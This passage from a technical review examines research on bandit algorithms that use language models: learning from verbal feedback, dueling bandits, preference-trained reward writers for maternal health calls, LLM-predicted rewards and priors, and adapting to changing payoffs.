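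- The learner has a verifier, a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that equals 0 if the feedback is consistent with the hypothesis and is positive, up to 1, if it is not.
- The feedback is unbiased. If a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss on the feedback that results.

Like a software test, the verifier can rule out a hypothesis but cannot prove it right. The last assumption allows for occasional misreadings, but it fails when politeness consistently makes a wrong hypothesis fit the comments better than the true one. Xu and colleagues show that if the verifier's average error can be as large as $\Delta$, the regret bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ that accumulates every round, and collecting more feedback does not remove it.

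### Three bits and one right answer

Suppose an action is a string of three bits and only 101 is right. There are eight possible strings, and the learner starts with 000.

| Feedback on 000 | Strings still possible | Most tries ever needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 7 | 8 |
| "The first mistake is in bit 1" | 4 | 4 |
| "Bits 1 and 3 are wrong" | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a learner must guess a three-bit string. If the feedback is only "wrong", each failed guess rules out one string, so the learner may need eight attempts. If the feedback identifies every wrong bit, the learner can flip those bits and succeed by the second attempt. With 20 bits, the worst case is over a million attempts with the first kind of feedback and still two with the second.

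For this example, Xu and colleagues define the verifier's loss as the share of bits on which the hypothesis and the feedback disagree. After the detailed feedback on 000, the hypothesis "101 is right" has a loss of 0, while "100 is right" has a loss of 1/3 because it implies that the third bit was correct.

The transfer eluder dimension measures how informative feedback is. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could still teach the learner something about the reward, meaning that two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree noticeably about this action's reward. A smaller number means more informative feedback. In the three-bit problem, the dimension is 1 for the detailed feedback and 7 for the bare signal, because the eighth string follows by elimination.

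Xu and colleagues prove that if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that give different rewards, this dimension is no larger than the corresponding dimension for learning from the reward itself. By this measure, learning from words is then no harder than learning from numbers, and sometimes exponentially easier.

A vague remark easily breaks the condition, and reading it too precisely can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the right answer is 101 and a kind teacher responds to 000 with "Almost!". If the learner takes this to mean that one bit is wrong, it keeps 100, 010 and 001 and discards the right answer. If it allows for one or two wrong bits, it keeps six strings, including the right one, but has learned very little.

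### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, works by elimination. In each round it does the following:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average loss on the feedback so far is close to the lowest.
2. If some action is the best one under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis promises.

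A promising action either turns out well or produces feedback that can discredit the hypothesis that recommended it. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d},$$

leaving out some logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension. The bound on average regret per round falls towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss has a more convenient form, such as a squared error, the bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes only four times as many.

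The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If the feedback names the best action but gives no information about the others, $d$ can be infinite even though the problem is trivial. Step 2 handles this case by letting the learner stop exploring once the same action is best under every hypothesis.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose three hypotheses, each with an action, and then score every action under every hypothesis. They tested this version on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with up to 20 moves per game. It earned more hidden reward than a version of HELiX without step 2. It also earned more than the same model reasoning once and then acting, but used about four times as many tokens.

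They also checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the model's proposals in about 96% of the steps. But Battleship feedback is precise. It includes whether a shot hit, which ship it hit, and where all earlier shots landed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the exploration method than for the model's ability to interpret vague language.

The practical version also departs from the theory. In one published exchange, the model was prompted to rate actions by how well they match a hypothesis, not to estimate their reward. The hypothesis concerned a two-cell ship, and the matching shot scored a perfect 1 even though the ships in the game occupy three, four and five cells. Since each action tends to score highly under its own hypothesis, ties are likely, and HELiX breaks them in favor of whatever the model listed first, so part of its exploration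 may come from the order of the list.

### Comparisons instead of scores

People often find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to score either one. A dueling bandit learns from such choices. In each round it picks two arms and observes which one wins. The usual goal is to find the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm more than half the time.

Strong regret measures how far both chosen arms fall short of the best arm, while weak regret counts only the better of the two. Suppose the best arm beats another 70% of the time. Pairing them adds $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. To stop adding strong regret, the learner has to pair the best arm with itself, which amounts to committing to that arm and ending the comparisons.

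In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models a written history of simulated duels and had them choose the next pair of arms to compare. With five arms and consistently ordered preferences, GPT-4 Turbo found the best arm quickly and had lower weak regret than the standard algorithms. But it kept comparing the same few leading arms and never settled on one, even when the prompt told it to. OpenAI's o1-preview was better at settling, but sometimes chose two poor arms. Both models wrongly treated a duel between an arm and itself as impossible.

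GPT-4 Turbo also relied too much on early results. When Xia and colleagues added a false history in which every other arm had beaten the best one ten times, the model kept choosing inferior arms. Its long-run results also worsened with ten arms and with cyclic preferences.

Their remedy, called LEAD, combines the model with a standard algorithm. The model suggests two arms, and the winner of their duel then faces the other remaining arms in turn. As soon as it loses, the system runs one round of a method called Interleaved Filter 2, which compares arms systematically and eliminates the weak ones. The two phases alternate until one arm is left. With $K$ arms, the expected strong regret is at most of order

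$$\frac{K \log T}{\varepsilon},$$

again leaving out some logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the best arm's chance of beating the runner-up exceeds one half. This holds however bad the model's suggestions are, and good suggestions reduce weak regret further. In the experiments, LEAD found the best arm within 2,000 steps even when the prompt told the model to aim for the worst result, while the regret of GPT-4 Turbo alone kept growing.

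No health worker would make 2,000 comparisons. The simulated duels had fixed probabilities, and Xia and colleagues tested LEAD only on the easier version of the problem, where preferences are consistent. Real preferences can form a cycle. Someone might prefer plan A to B because it reaches older women, B to C because it reaches poorer ones, and C to A because it makes more evening calls. No plan then beats both of the others, and the comparisons don't show why.

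### Training a reward writer on uncertain preferences

Comparisons can also train the language model that writes rewards, so that it needs fewer comparisons later. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) did this for ARMMAN's calls in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate rewards for each of 190 requests, such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries". The researchers simulated the policy for each reward and had GPT-4o-mini compare 50 pairs of results per request, for a total of 9,500 comparisons.

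Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train on such data. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. It can also teach the model the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore asked the judge about each pair ten times and recorded the share $q$ of answers that favoured the first reward. Their method, DPO-PRO, supposes that the true probability could be anywhere in the range

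$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, and trains on whichever value in that range is worst for the current model. The setting $\rho$ controls the amount of caution. With $\rho = 0.1$, an evenly split judge gives a range of about 0.34 to 0.66, and a judge that prefers the first reward nine times out of ten gives about 0.81 to nearly 1. The method thus discourages the model from becoming confident where the judge was undecided.

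If all ten answers agree, the range shrinks to a single point and DPO-PRO behaves exactly like DPO. DPO-PRO protects against a judge that contradicts itself, but not against one that makes the same mistake every time, such as consistently preferring a certain tone or rewards that look thorough.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the resulting policies with those from the rewards in the training data. They also repeated the training with noise equivalent to flipping 30% of the preferences. DrDPO is an earlier method designed to withstand errors in the data.

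| Training data | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 55.0% wins | 40.0% wins | 35.3% wins |
| With 30% noise | 45.0% wins | 54.8% wins | 63.9% wins |

Ordinary DPO did best on the original preferences and DPO-PRO on the noisy ones. Strangely, DPO-PRO's win rate almost doubled when noise was added. On a general test of chat answers, every method got worse as noise increased, as one would expect. As the group suggested for Phi-3 Mini, the added noise may have kept the model from learning errors in the original labels, or the win rates may be unreliable. No health worker took part. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training data and judged the results, so the scores measure agreement with that model.

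In the published examples, the DPO-PRO model was more cautious than the DPO model and added fewer bonuses. For a request to favour midday calls to women registered through an NGO, the DPO model gave a bonus of 3 for the slot from 10:30 to 12:30 and 2 for the slot from 12:30 to 3:00. The DPO-PRO model rewarded only the later slot. For young and elderly women, both models added a bonus for low education, which nobody had requested, and the DPO model added another for low income.

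Kim and colleagues describe the narrower readings as more conservative. Dropping an irrelevant bonus for low income is clearly an improvement, but the narrower definition of midday excludes women who are free at noon, which could be a mistake, depending on what the health worker meant.

### Asking a question or showing the outcome

A clarifying question can settle a missing criterion. Answering "Does midday include 10:30 to 12:30?" takes a few seconds and removes an ambiguity that remained after thousands of noisy comparisons. For the "Technically Challenged" request, the system could ask whether the health worker meant women who share a phone.

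Some questions help more than others. After "Almost!" in the three-bit problem, the learner could ask how many bits are wrong, but the answer, two, still leaves three possible strings, whereas asking which bits are wrong leaves one. When a person has expressed only a mood, asking why is more useful than asking for a rating, since a rating of 2 out of 5 would not reveal the cause.

HELiX's second step suggests that the model should ask a health worker to clarify a request only when plausible readings of it lead to different calls. Otherwise, the question wastes the health worker's time. This rule is an inference from the theory and has not yet been tested with health workers. It also depends on the model considering the right reading.

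Asking the user a question works less well when the ambiguity is about degree, because few people know whether "slightly" means a weight of 1.5 or 2.5. In the earlier example of two mothers and one call, a weight of 1.5 changes nothing, while 2.5 moves the call to mother B. A health worker who sees both allocations can choose between them without thinking about weights. She would also see the loss in total engagement, which she might not have expected from a slight preference.

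Predicted outcomes help only to the extent that the simulation is accurate and the display includes what matters to her, such as the combinations of features that DLM's list left out. If she rejects both allocations without saying why, the system still has no information about why she is dissatisfied, and it should ask what is wrong before it changes the reward again.

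## Using a language model's reward predictions inside a bandit

A reward derived from a comment gives the learner information about an arm it has already tried. A bandit algorithm must also estimate the rewards of untried arms, and a language model can help with that too. For example, it may predict before any trial that a keen hiker will respond to a charity appeal about forests. The rewards here are ordinary numbers, such as 1 for a donation and 0 for none. As in TS-LLM, the hybrid mentioned earlier, the language model only predicts the rewards, and a classical algorithm picks the arm.

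*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TS-LLM, which combines a language model's ability to predict numbers from examples with a classical algorithm's exploration. The designer also does not have to specify the form of the reward function in advance. This helps because a classical algorithm built for linear rewards can fail if the true rewards are not linear.

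### Temperature in place of uncertainty

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff. Every round, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with 2 successes in 4 tries and an arm with 50 in 100 both average 0.5, but the distribution for the less tested arm is much wider, so some of its draws are high enough for the algorithm to try it again. The distributions narrow as results come in, so exploration fades.

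TS-LLM replaces these draws with a language model's predictions:

1. The prompt lists the features of every arm picked so far and the payoff it gave.
2. For each available arm, the system adds that arm's features and asks the model to predict the payoff.
3. The system picks the arm with the highest prediction.
4. It observes the real payoff and adds it to the list.

The randomness comes from the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers to the same prompt vary. TS-LLM starts with a high temperature, so the arm with the highest predicted reward varies, and lowers the temperature over time. In a test with linear rewards, this worked better than any fixed temperature Sun and colleagues tried.

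Temperature is only a rough substitute for uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, uncertainty about an arm shrinks only when the learner tries that arm, whereas TS-LLM lowers the temperature for all arms on a schedule. Late in a run, an arm the learner has hardly tried gets the same low temperature as one it has tried fifty times. The model's predictions may still vary more for the less familiar arm, but this isn't guaranteed.

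### Exploring by formula

Sun and colleagues' other main algorithm, RO-LLM, sets the temperature to 0 to get steady predictions and explores by means of a formula from an existing algorithm, SquareCB. If $g_i$ is the gap between the highest predicted payoff and the prediction for arm $i$, every arm except the predicted best has probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma\, g_i}$$

of being picked, and the predicted best arm gets the remaining probability. Suppose the predictions for three arms are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, with $\mu = 3$ and $\gamma = 10$. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, so the weaker arms have probabilities of $1/4$ and $1/8$, which leaves $5/8$ for the best. Raising $\gamma$ to 100 gives the best arm about 90%. In the experiments, $\gamma = 1$ caused far too much exploration. A value of 10 worked well for linear rewards, but 5 was better for a harder, non-linear problem.

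### Predicting compared with picking

Sun and colleagues tested both algorithms with GPT-3.5 Turbo on problems with 16 arms, each described by four numbers, and four types of reward function. They compared the algorithms with a model that picked the arm itself, using the best of 32 prompts from earlier work. Both algorithms had lower regret than that model for all four types of reward function. TS-LLM did better than RO-LLM, but RO-LLM's results varied less from run to run.

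Two tasks with real text help explain when predicting rewards is useful. In the first, the learner matched passages to concept names. Having the model pick a name directly worked about as well as TS-LLM, presumably because the names gave the model most of the information it needed. In the second, the learner matched product descriptions to tags that appeared only as numbers. The model could not guess what the tags meant and had to learn by trial and error, and TS-LLM did far better than direct picking. Its lead grew when the number of arms rose from 10 to 30.

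These comparisons do not include a standard bandit without a language model, so they cannot show whether the model was needed. A version for dueling bandits, which predicts the chance that one arm beats another, was compared only with random choice. It also takes a lot of compute. With 16 arms and 15 sampled opponents for each, it needs 240 predictions to choose one arm of the pair and 16 more to choose the other, while TS-LLM needs 16 per round.

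### Starting from simulated preferences

A cheaper approach is to use the language model only before the bandit starts serving real users. This helps with the "cold start" problem, in which a new bandit's early choices are close to random because it has no data. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) applies this approach to newly posted comments, many of which have little or no feedback when the system has to decide whether to show them.

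Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, create the starting data as follows:

1. They generate artificial users with features such as age, job and location, and describe each one in words.
2. They ask a language model to take on each user's persona and choose between two arms. They present the pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.
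3. They count how often each arm wins and turn the counts into rewards.
4. They train a bandit on these rewards, then let it continue learning from real users.

They use comparisons because the model gave almost identical scores when it rated arms separately from 0 to 100. If an arm's true chance of success is $p_i$, and the model compares $K$ arms exactly as the user's own results would, its expected number of wins per round of comparisons is

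$$\frac{K}{2}\,p_i + \text{a constant}.$$

The arms therefore end up in the right order, provided that the model represents the user faithfully.

Both experiments used LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that assumes payoffs depend linearly on the features. It picks the arm with the highest total of estimated payoff and a bonus for uncertainty. In one experiment, it chose among four styles of charity e-mail: formal, emotional, informative and personal. GPT-4o simulated all 1,000 donors, and other models supplied the starting preferences.

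The other experiment used a survey in which 1,970 people each made five choices between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in features such as efficacy and side effects. The bandit trained on 10,000 artificial users before it received the real answers.

| Source of the starting preferences | Regret reduction, charity e-mails | Regret reduction, vaccine survey |
|---|---|---|
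| GPT-3.5 | 14.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Mistral Small | 17.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 20.3% |

The reductions are for the first 1,000 steps, compared with a bandit that had no earlier training. GPT-4o's high figure for the e-mails is an upper bound, because the same model also simulated the donors. The other models achieved between 55% and 66% of that reduction. The vaccine result is better evidence because people made the choices.

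The benefit shrank as real data accumulated. GPT-3.5's preferences reduced regret in the vaccine experiment by 19.2% after 1,000 steps, 14.9% after 2,000 and 8.1% after all 9,855. Part of this decline occurs because total regret keeps growing, so a fixed early saving becomes a smaller share of it. Leaving out personal details such as age and income still left a 14.8% reduction at 1,000 steps.

### When the model's prediction is wrong

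A starting belief of this kind is called a prior, and its effect depends on how much weight it gets. Suppose a language model predicts that an arm succeeds 70% of the time, and the designer gives this prediction the weight of 10 observations. The learner then starts with the equivalent of 7 successes in 10 tries. Suppose also that the arm's true success rate is 30%, and that another arm has a known rate of 40%.

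| Real pulls | Real successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| 20 | 6 | 13/30 = 0.43 |
| 30 | 9 | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| 100 | 30 | 37/110 = 0.34 |

After 20 pulls, the worse arm still looks better than its rival. A learner that always picks the higher estimate would switch after about 30 pulls. Each of them costs 0.1 in expected reward, so the total regret is about 3. In general, if the results match the true rate, the number of pulls before the switch is

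$$\text{weight} \times \frac{\text{prediction} - \text{rival}}{\text{rival} - \text{truth}} = 10 \times \frac{0.7 - 0.4}{0.4 - 0.3} = 30.$$

With a weight of 100 observations, the same mistake would last for 300 pulls and cost about 30.

Underrating a good arm can be worse because the learner may never try the arm and so never discover the mistake. Suppose the model predicts 0.10 for an arm whose true rate is 0.50, again with a weight of 10. A learner that always picks the higher estimate would stay with the 0.40 arm forever. Thompson sampling would at first try the better arm in only about 1 round in 100. With a weight of 100, Thompson sampling would practically never try it.

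A language model can also rank the arms correctly but get the scale of their rewards wrong. Suppose simulated preferences give two e-mails starting rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, but their real donation rates are 2% and 1%. As the bandit sends the better e-mail, its estimate for that e-mail falls towards 0.02, soon passing below 0.4. The bandit then switches to the worse e-mail, whose inflated estimate it has not yet tested. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates the order of the rewards and not their size, but consider this enough to find the best arm.

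In their charity experiment, Alamdari and colleagues trained the bandit on 20 simulated interactions per artificial user, or 20,000 for 1,000 users, before running 1,000 steps with the simulated donors. Ordinary LinUCB gives every observation equal weight, so a designer who doubts the model should discount the artificial ones. Alamdari and colleagues saw no harm from their priors but warn that a badly mismatched one could do worse than a cold start. A designer can test for this before launch by corrupting the artificial preferences. *Robustness of LLM Initialized Bandits for Recommendation under Noisy Priors* does so with random noise and flipped answers in three survey-based tasks.

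*LLM-PriorCB* uses a language model to estimate rewards in advance from the text of each situation and action, then turns these estimates into a separate prior for each arm. A linear bandit then learns from real feedback without calling the model again. The regret bound gets worse as the prior gets further from the truth, but average regret per round still falls towards zero. In tests on film recommendations and on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, *LLM-PriorCB* had lower regret than both LinUCB and Alamdari and colleagues' method.

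### A cancer treatment simulation

Priors are especially attractive in medicine, where random early choices could harm patients. Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri (2025), in *Prior-informed optimization of treatment recommendation via bandit algorithms*, built a system to choose chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer. Their language model extracts data from doctors' notes, but a conventional machine-learning method, XGBoost, predicts the rewards, meaning how a patient would respond to each treatment. The design uses these predictions and historical outcomes to set the bandit's starting point.

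An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly extracted 93.2% of the fields from 25 documents. XGBoost predicted outcomes with 84.3% accuracy. This figure covers only treatments that patients had received, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the others.

They then tested several bandits on artificial patients for 5,000 rounds. KernelUCB, which can learn non-linear patterns, did best, with an average reward of about 0.60, compared with about 0.36 for LinUCB and 0.20 for random choice. XGBoost also supplied the rewards in this simulation, so the scores measure how well each bandit learned XGBoost's predictions, not how well patients would do.

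The results also do not show that the priors helped, because they do not compare the same bandit with and without a prior. In the tuning runs, KernelUCB picked treatments almost at random for the first 20 rounds, which is odd for an algorithm meant to start with useful knowledge.

### The cheaper alternative

A bandit can use text without a language model's predictions. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an ordinary bandit learns from those. *LLMs-augmented Contextual Bandit* (2023) was an early proposal for doing this. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with bandits that use a language model's predictions.

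They also proposed LLMP-UCB, an algorithm with a better measure of uncertainty than TS-LLM's. It prompts the model several times to predict each arm's payoff, then scores the arm by the average prediction plus the standard deviation. An arm with predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 scores about 0.68. An arm with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 has a lower average but scores about 0.82, so the algorithm tries it. If the model keeps predicting the same wrong number for an arm, the standard deviation is zero and the arm gets no bonus for uncertainty.

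Berdica and colleagues first tested the algorithms on artificial film recommendations, using six rules to generate the rewards. The table gives total regret (lower is better), averaged over five seeds. The last two columns show versions of LLMP-UCB that use a separate prompt for each arm or one prompt for all arms.

| What determines the reward | LinUCB | Thompson sampling | Model picks the arm | Model predicts arms separately | Model predicts arms together |
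|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| A language model's judgement | 43.2 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Linear numerical rule | 36.6 | 54.0 | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 |
| Polynomial rule | 351.9 | 317.1 | 302.7 | 378.6 | 374.2 |
| Piecewise linear rule | 181.6 | 152.8 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Sines and exponentials | 23.0 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 |

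Berdica and colleagues conclude that LLMP-UCB does best when the reward depends on language. Their results clearly support this only for rewards based on extracted text features, and only when the model predicts all arms together. With those rewards, predicting each arm separately did worse than LinUCB or Thompson sampling. When a language model judged the films, the gap between LLMP-UCB's 35.6 and LinUCB's 43.2 was about one standard deviation. A language-model predictor may also have an unfair advantage in predicting another language model's judgements. For the numerical rules, a conventional bandit was always the best or close to it.

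The next experiments used real text. In Banking77, the learner assigns a bank customer's complaint to one of 77 categories and finds out only whether it was right. TREC is the same task with questions, sorted into 6 or 50 categories. LinUCB on embeddings often matched or beat the language-model methods when the categories were similar in meaning. Predicting all arms together worked well with 6 categories but poorly with 77, and was also the slowest method.

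Asking a language model about 77 categories separately, five times each, takes 385 answers for a single complaint, while LinUCB needs one embedding and a little arithmetic. Berdica and colleagues say LinUCB reduces time and deployment effort by orders of magnitude.

They recommend a two-step test for deciding whether a language model is worth using:

1. Consider what the reward depends on. If it requires a judgement about the text that goes beyond similarity of meaning, a language model is probably worthwhile. If it depends only on numbers or structure, even in a non-linear way, a numerical bandit is enough.
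2. If the answer is unclear, run LinUCB with embeddings of several lengths. If its accuracy levels off near the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model is not worth the cost.

LinUCB learns faster with short embeddings (2 to 16 numbers) but ends up more accurate with longer ones (up to 768). The second step also requires the language model's accuracy, so somebody still has to run the model on at least a sample of the task.

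The text-sorting experiments used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Today's much stronger models might do better where the reward requires judgement, so the accuracy comparison needs repeating for each new model. A designer who finds that embeddings are good enough can still use a language model to set the priors, as *LLM-PriorCB* does, without running it in every round.

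## Adapting when rewards or priorities change

Most of the bandits discussed so far had fixed payoffs. In a long-running programme, calls that worked in spring may stop working during the harvest, or a funder may ask for more attention to teenage mothers. In a team of learning agents, each agent's results also depend on what the others have learned. These changes need different responses, and usually only new priorities require a new reward function.

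| What changes | Example | New reward function? | What to do with old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs drift | A call now brings fewer mothers back | No | Forget it faster |
| Priorities change | Teenage mothers now come first | Yes | Keep the outcomes and score them again |
| Other agents learn | A robot's usual route fills up with other robots | Usually not | Discount data that reflects their old behaviour |

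A simple way to tell drift from a change of priorities is to show the health worker some old outcomes with their scores. If she still agrees with the scores, the reward function is fine and the learner's estimates are out of date. If she disagrees, the reward function needs to change, but the records of who received a call and who then listened are as informative as before. A restless-bandit planner can therefore keep its transition probabilities and recompute the Whittle indices, whereas the Decision-Language Model trains new policies for every request.

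An algorithm's success with one kind of change is weak evidence that it will handle another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting states, the observations, how the system carries out chosen actions, the dynamics and the reward. In its experiments, the ranking of three standard algorithms depended on which of these changed.

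### Forgetting as the baseline

Suppose an arm pays 0.8 for 100 pulls and then drops to 0.2, while a rival always pays 0.5. A learner that uses the plain average of all its pulls still prefers the first arm long after the drop. After $n$ further pulls, the average is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + n \times 0.2}{100 + n},$$

which falls to 0.5 only at $n = 100$. An average over the last 50 pulls reaches 0.5 after 25 pulls and 0.2 after 50. Each pull after the drop costs 0.3 compared with the rival.

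| Method | Pulls before the switch | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 | 30 |
| Discounting, where each pull's weight shrinks by 2% per new pull | 31 | 9.3 |
| Average of the last 50 pulls | 25 | 7.5 |
| Change detector | 11 | 3.3 |

The change detector here is CUSUM (cumulative sum). It adds up how far each payoff falls short of the expected 0.8, minus an allowance, and keeps the total at or above zero. With an allowance of 0.1, each pull after the drop adds 0.5, so the total passes an alarm threshold of 5 on the eleventh pull.

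Real rewards are noisy, so a learner that uses a short window often abandons a good arm by mistake. If an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 50 pulls has a standard error of about 0.07, and an average of 10 pulls about 0.16. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that for a standard window-based algorithm, no window length achieves the best possible growth of regret, even when rewards change at most once. False alarms also waste rounds. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) notes that when a reset makes a learner discard its window, the learner must explore for roughly another window's worth of rounds.

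A learner must also notice when an arm it has stopped using improves. Sliding-window UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. *Ballad* (2026) uses it to decide which language model to call during a long search for better algorithms, because a model that helps early on may stop contributing later. It picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar U^W + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log \min(t, W)}{n^W}},$$

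where $\bar U^W$ is the arm's average payoff over the last $W$ rounds, $n^W$ is how often the learner picked it in those rounds, and $\beta$ sets the amount of exploration. If an arm has no pulls in the window, its score is infinite and the learner must try it again. This works because the window covers the last $W$ rounds of the whole bandit. If it covered each arm's own last $W$ pulls, an unused arm would keep its old estimate indefinitely. *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) notes that few studies have compared these two kinds of window in depth.

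All these methods need only a little arithmetic per round, so a language model has to outperform them to justify its extra computation. It probably has the best chance of doing so when it can use information that the payoffs do not contain, such as news that the harvest has begun.

### Asking GPT-3.5 whether to explore

In 2023, De Curtò and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in simulations where the payoff distributions changed halfway through a run or the average payoffs rose and fell slowly. Chen and colleagues cite this work as an example of adapting to shifting rewards. Before a choice, GPT-3.5 received the number of times the learner had pulled each arm and each arm's average payoff so far. It then answered "explore" or "exploit". The program picked a random arm if the answer was "explore" and the arm with the highest average if it was "exploit". Some passages in the paper describe the model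 as choosing between named algorithms, but the implementation used these two options.

This is close to epsilon-greedy, a standard method that picks a random arm in a fixed share of rounds and the best-looking arm otherwise. GPT-3.5 in effect replaced the random draw that decides when to explore. The researchers compared its curve of average reward over time with those of epsilon-greedy and ordinary UCB. They report that GPT-3.5 often matched or outperformed these methods, as did an open model fine-tuned with QLoRA, a memory-saving technique. They left out Thompson sampling partly to save computation, although it takes far less computation than calling GPT-3.5.

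The study extended the problem to changing payoffs but did not adapt the two baseline algorithms, which used averages over the whole history without a window, discounting or a change detector. Matching these baselines is therefore little evidence that a language model can beat an algorithm that simply forgets older data.

GPT-3.5 received the same slow-moving averages. In the example above, 50 pulls after the drop, it would see that the first arm had 150 pulls and an average of 0.6, but not that the last 50 pulls averaged 0.2, and "exploit" would still select the wrong arm. To save calls, the program also reused the model's earlier advice when the averages had barely moved. The first bad payoff lowers the average only from 0.8 to 0.794, so the program might not consult the model right after the drop, when new advice was needed.

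### Two papers credited with adapting rewards

Chen and colleagues also say two 2024 papers show that language models can detect changes in reward patterns and adapt reward structures online, but no language model alters a reward in either paper.

In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) studied content moderation with a fixed reward. Withholding a comment earned 0.5, publishing a harmless one earned 1, and publishing a toxic one earned -0.5. A comment is therefore worth publishing if its chance of being toxic is below one third. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to predict these rewards, then compared several forms of Thompson sampling against a policy that always takes the action with the higher predicted reward.

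Thompson sampling generally had lower regret than the greedy method on the four collections of comments and film reviews. The greedy method sometimes kept choosing a poor option, much as a learner with a pessimistic prior may never try a good arm. The results support estimating uncertainty when a language model predicts rewards, but payoffs did not change over time in these experiments.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on repeated choices between actions whose losses varied at random, followed a trend or rose and fell in cycles. The models also played repeated games against one another. In the main experiments, the models were given the loss from every action after each round, which is more information than a bandit algorithm gets. Their average regret per round usually fell over time, and GPT-4 sometimes beat standard algorithms.

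GPT-4 failed on two simple sequences. In one, the better action alternated each round, but noise made the pattern harder to see. In the other, whichever action GPT-4 favoured received a loss of 10 and the other received 0. On a sequence that alternated predictably and then settled on one good action, GPT-4 did very well when given the full history but much worse when given only the total loss for each action. Totals leave out the order of events, as did the averages given to GPT-3.5.

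The usual measure of regret can hide a failure to adapt, because it compares the learner with the best single action over the whole run. In the earlier example, 200 pulls of the first arm earn $80 + 20 = 100$, and 200 pulls of the rival also earn 100. A learner that never switches therefore has zero regret, although switching on time would have earned 130. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action in each round, so it counts the 30 lost by not switching.

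The credit is therefore mostly undeserved. Park and colleagues provide evidence that language models can recognize some patterns in changing losses, but the models use those patterns to choose actions rather than to design or adapt reward functions.

### People and models on a drifting bandit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a task from psychology in which four arms start with average payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The averages then drift for 300 rounds according to

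$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.9836\,\mu_t + 0.0164 \times 50 + \text{noise}.$$

Each average tends back towards 50, and without the noise its distance from 50 would halve about every 42 rounds. The noise keeps the averages moving, with a long-run standard deviation of about 9 points, so an arm that was poor a hundred rounds ago may now be the best.

The 31 people had the lowest regret. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse when they answered directly. Models that reasoned before answering came closer to human performance and beat the standard algorithms. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did particularly well.

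Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model of each player's choices that separates random exploration from directed exploration, in which a player deliberately tries the arms it is least sure about. People did both, but even the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration. This is a serious weakness when payoffs drift, because a learner's knowledge of an arm becomes less accurate the longer it goes without trying that arm. Both the language models and UCB tended to commit heavily to one arm by about round 50, before they had seen enough evidence of change.

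The comparison with algorithms has the same flaw as De Curtò and colleagues' study, since UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy were all in their standard forms for fixed payoffs. A bandit algorithm built on a Kalman filter, which Zhang and colleagues already used to model the players' beliefs, would have made a fairer comparison. The filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, and its uncertainty about an arm grows while nobody picks it, so the algorithm would explore neglected arms automatically. The language models in the study are also well behind today's best, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

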